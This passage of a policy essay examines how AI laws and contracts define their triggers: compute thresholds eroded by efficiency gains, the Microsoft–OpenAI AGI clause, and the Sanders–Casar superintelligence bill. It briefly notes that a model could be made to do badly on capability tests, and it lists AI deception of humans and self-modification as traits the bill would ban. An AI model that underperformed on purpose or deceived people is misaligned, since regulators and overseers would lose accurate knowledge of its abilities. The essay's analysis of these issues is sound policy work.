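EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. Developers have since found ways to get more out of each operation. In Anthropic's 2025 estimate, better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in computing power each year. If that rate has continued, then in December 2026 a developer can match a 10²⁵ model of three years earlier with

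10²⁵ / 2.8³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations

That is 1/22 of the threshold. Today, 10²⁵ operations achieve what would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁶ in 2023, which is more than California's threshold.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would need 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If we include Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain from improvements after the main training, the figure drops to 1.7 × 10²². Researchers don't know the rate of efficiency progress well. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing power, and attributes 45% of the uncertainty in its answer to that rate.

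A tax bracket not adjusted for inflation has a similar fault. Suppose a higher tax rate starts at $100,000, and prices and wages both double. Someone who used to earn $60,000 now earns $120,000 and pays the higher rate, although the money buys no more than before. Inflation will also lower the real value of SB 53's revenue limit. After ten years of 3% inflation, $500 million will be worth what $372 million is worth today.

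Inflation reduces what a fixed sum of money is worth, but a fixed amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed computing threshold. Training budgets are growing too, so more developers cross the threshold, just as more taxpayers cross a fixed bracket when wages rise.

This makes it unclear what adjusting the threshold for "inflation" would mean. To keep covering the capability that 10²⁵ operations produced in 2023, the EU would have to lower the threshold to 4.6 × 10²³. To keep covering only the largest training runs, it would have to raise the threshold as fast as computing power grows. If that growth is 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, the threshold after three years would be 7.4 × 10²⁶ (10²⁵ × 4.2³), about 1,600 times the lower figure.

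Both laws tend to follow the largest models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a moving baseline, and California's Department of Technology must recommend definitions that fit frontier models. But the AI Act also gives two reasons for changing its threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only a few companies, because large training runs become affordable to more of them.

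Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger it addresses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when other models overtake it, so a threshold meant to prevent such help should fall. Raising the threshold makes more sense if the aim is for regulators to watch models with abilities nobody has seen before.

### The case for keeping a computing threshold

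Developers can work out the number before they start training. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer knows months ahead that the EU's rules will apply. No test score is available that early. Developers could also make a model do badly on a test, whereas records of chips and electricity give inspectors something to check. California's law tells the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Counting operations does well on all of these.

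Certainty also makes a threshold easier to avoid. The same developer could cut the model to 160 billion parameters and stay just below the line, at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Or it could train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Keep the Future Human, a proposal to cap training at 10²⁷ operations, counts the larger model's training as well. A small model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations on the output of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ would count as 2.2 × 10²⁵. The proposal also caps the speed at which a system may run, at 10²⁰ operations a second, because a limit on training doesn't cover the computing power a model uses when it answers.

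A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests and report to a regulator, but it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous and becomes less accurate every year it isn't revised.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make a contract depend on capability itself. When they became partners in 2019, OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's Charter defines AGI without specifying a year or a list of tasks. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had met that definition (Fortune, 2025). Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according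 to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway.

The companies added a profit test in 2023. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Futurism gives roughly $92 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this test was added to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The companies have not published the wording, so it is unclear whether the profits alone would have been enough.

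Profit depends on prices, costs and demand as well as on what a system can do. Suppose an AI system does office tasks at a cost of $1 each, and a rival then launches an equally good one:

| | Before the rival | After the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Tasks a year | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Profit a year | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Time to reach $100 billion | 5 years | about 17 years |

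The system is as capable as before and does three times as much work, but AGI by this definition is now 12 years further away. A narrow product with no competitors could meet that definition much sooner.

A money-based test has one advantage: accountants can check profits. The reported wording lost this advantage because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, which someone has to forecast. The test does not measure general capability and makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their returns before losing their rights.

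Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI in October 2025, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end. So would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The terms also set computing thresholds for any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before OpenAI declared it. Microsoft said only that these thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

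A panel can weigh evidence that no formula covers, and it stopped OpenAI from deciding a question in which the company had a large financial interest. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so OpenAI would have paid $10 billion of each $50 billion it earned before a verdict. The experts on the panel would still have had to choose the tasks, the year and the people to compare AI with, unless the unpublished definition specified them.

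In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause in their agreement with calendar dates, which are easy to apply but unrelated to capability. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

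### The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to base a criminal law on a comparison with humans. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

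*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different fields or kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. News reports from the day they unveiled the bill, including Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describe a system that *exceeds* human ability. The reporters may just have been paraphrasing, but a system exactly as good as people would count only under the "match or exceed" wording.

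The summary gives no date for the human comparison and does not name a group of people, so the baseline is unstated. A court could reach very different results depending on how it filled the gap:

- **A typical adult in 2026 without AI tools.** Some existing models might already qualify, depending on which domains count.
- **The best human expert in each field.** A system would qualify much later.
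- **People using the AI tools of the day.** Almost no system would ever exceed them, because a person could hand in the AI's own answer.

The disempowerment test avoids comparing AI's abilities with people's, but it has a moving baseline too. Whether a system could overthrow a government depends on that government's defences, which will change.

Undated comparisons are common in American bills. S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. S. 2938, also from 2025, defines superintelligence in similar terms, according to LegisLetter's summary. But S. 2604's provisions would expire at the end of 2027, which leaves little time for the definition's meaning to change, and S. 2938 uses its definition to specify what the government should assess. By contrast, the Sanders–Casar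 bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Uplift and acceleration have to be measured against a baseline, and the reported wording doesn't give one. As with company thresholds, it matters whether uplift means help beyond the tools of 2021 or beyond what is already available.

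Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, those models already have a banned trait. This is a fair reading of the wording, and it makes the comparison with humans almost irrelevant in practice, since the precursor traits would apply first. Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a system needs only one of the traits to fall under the ban.

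Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also considers fully closed-loop AI research a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or harm. Such a rule would depend on whether people still take part in the research, so it would not need a base year or a measure of human ability. But it would have to define taking part, because otherwise a company could comply by paying one person to approve everything.

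### Drafting a legal trigger

Writers of financial contracts have come to prefer triggers that are easy to observe. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes how, after a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what their agreement covered. Catastrophe bonds, which cost investors money if a disaster strikes, have since moved towards measures such as wind speed at a particular place. But flooding from a storm often does great damage even where the wind was slow. Legislators who use a computing threshold accept the same kind of mismatch.

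A law that compares AI with people should specify the year, the group of people, the tools they may use and the tasks. A court in 2035 can apply the standard "better than the median accountant working without AI in 2026", provided that someone tested accountants in 2026 and kept the results. Such a standard takes longer to set up because the testing has to come first, and the tasks will gradually go out of date.

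California's yearly review keeps the threshold from being forgotten. But it also makes the rules less predictable for developers, who may start training a model below one threshold and finish above another. Judging each model by the threshold in force when its training began would solve this, though it would reward companies for starting early. A sunset date like the one in S. 2604 pushes legislators to revisit the rule, but the rule expires if they do nothing.

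A law can name a body to revise its list. In the EU this is the Commission, which can act faster than California's legislature because the legislature has to pass a new law. If the legislature adopted a January 2027 recommendation that same year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, by which time efficiency would have risen another 2.8-fold. In the EU, efficiency would rise 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold during the objection period of three to six months, plus whatever it gained while the Commission drafted the measure. Article II of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* would let an international agency help modify which activities count as dangerous. Giving a body more freedom to change the rule makes it harder for companies to plan and gives them more reason to lobby that body.

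The simplest rule for the time between revisions is to keep the old number until a new one takes effect. Everyone knows which number applies, but it becomes less accurate each month. Legislators could instead write in an automatic adjustment, as the United States does for tax brackets. Companies could still plan years ahead, but any error in the assumed rate would compound. If a law lowered its threshold 2.8-fold a year while efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be too low by a factor of 5.4 after five years.

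An automatic formula seems unwise for now because the rate of efficiency progress is so uncertain. It would be better to keep the old number and let a regulator designate individual models below it, as the Commission can. The regulator would need staff who can test models quickly, and a few developers would face a decision they couldn't predict from the number of operations. All other developers could still tell before training whether their models would be above the threshold.
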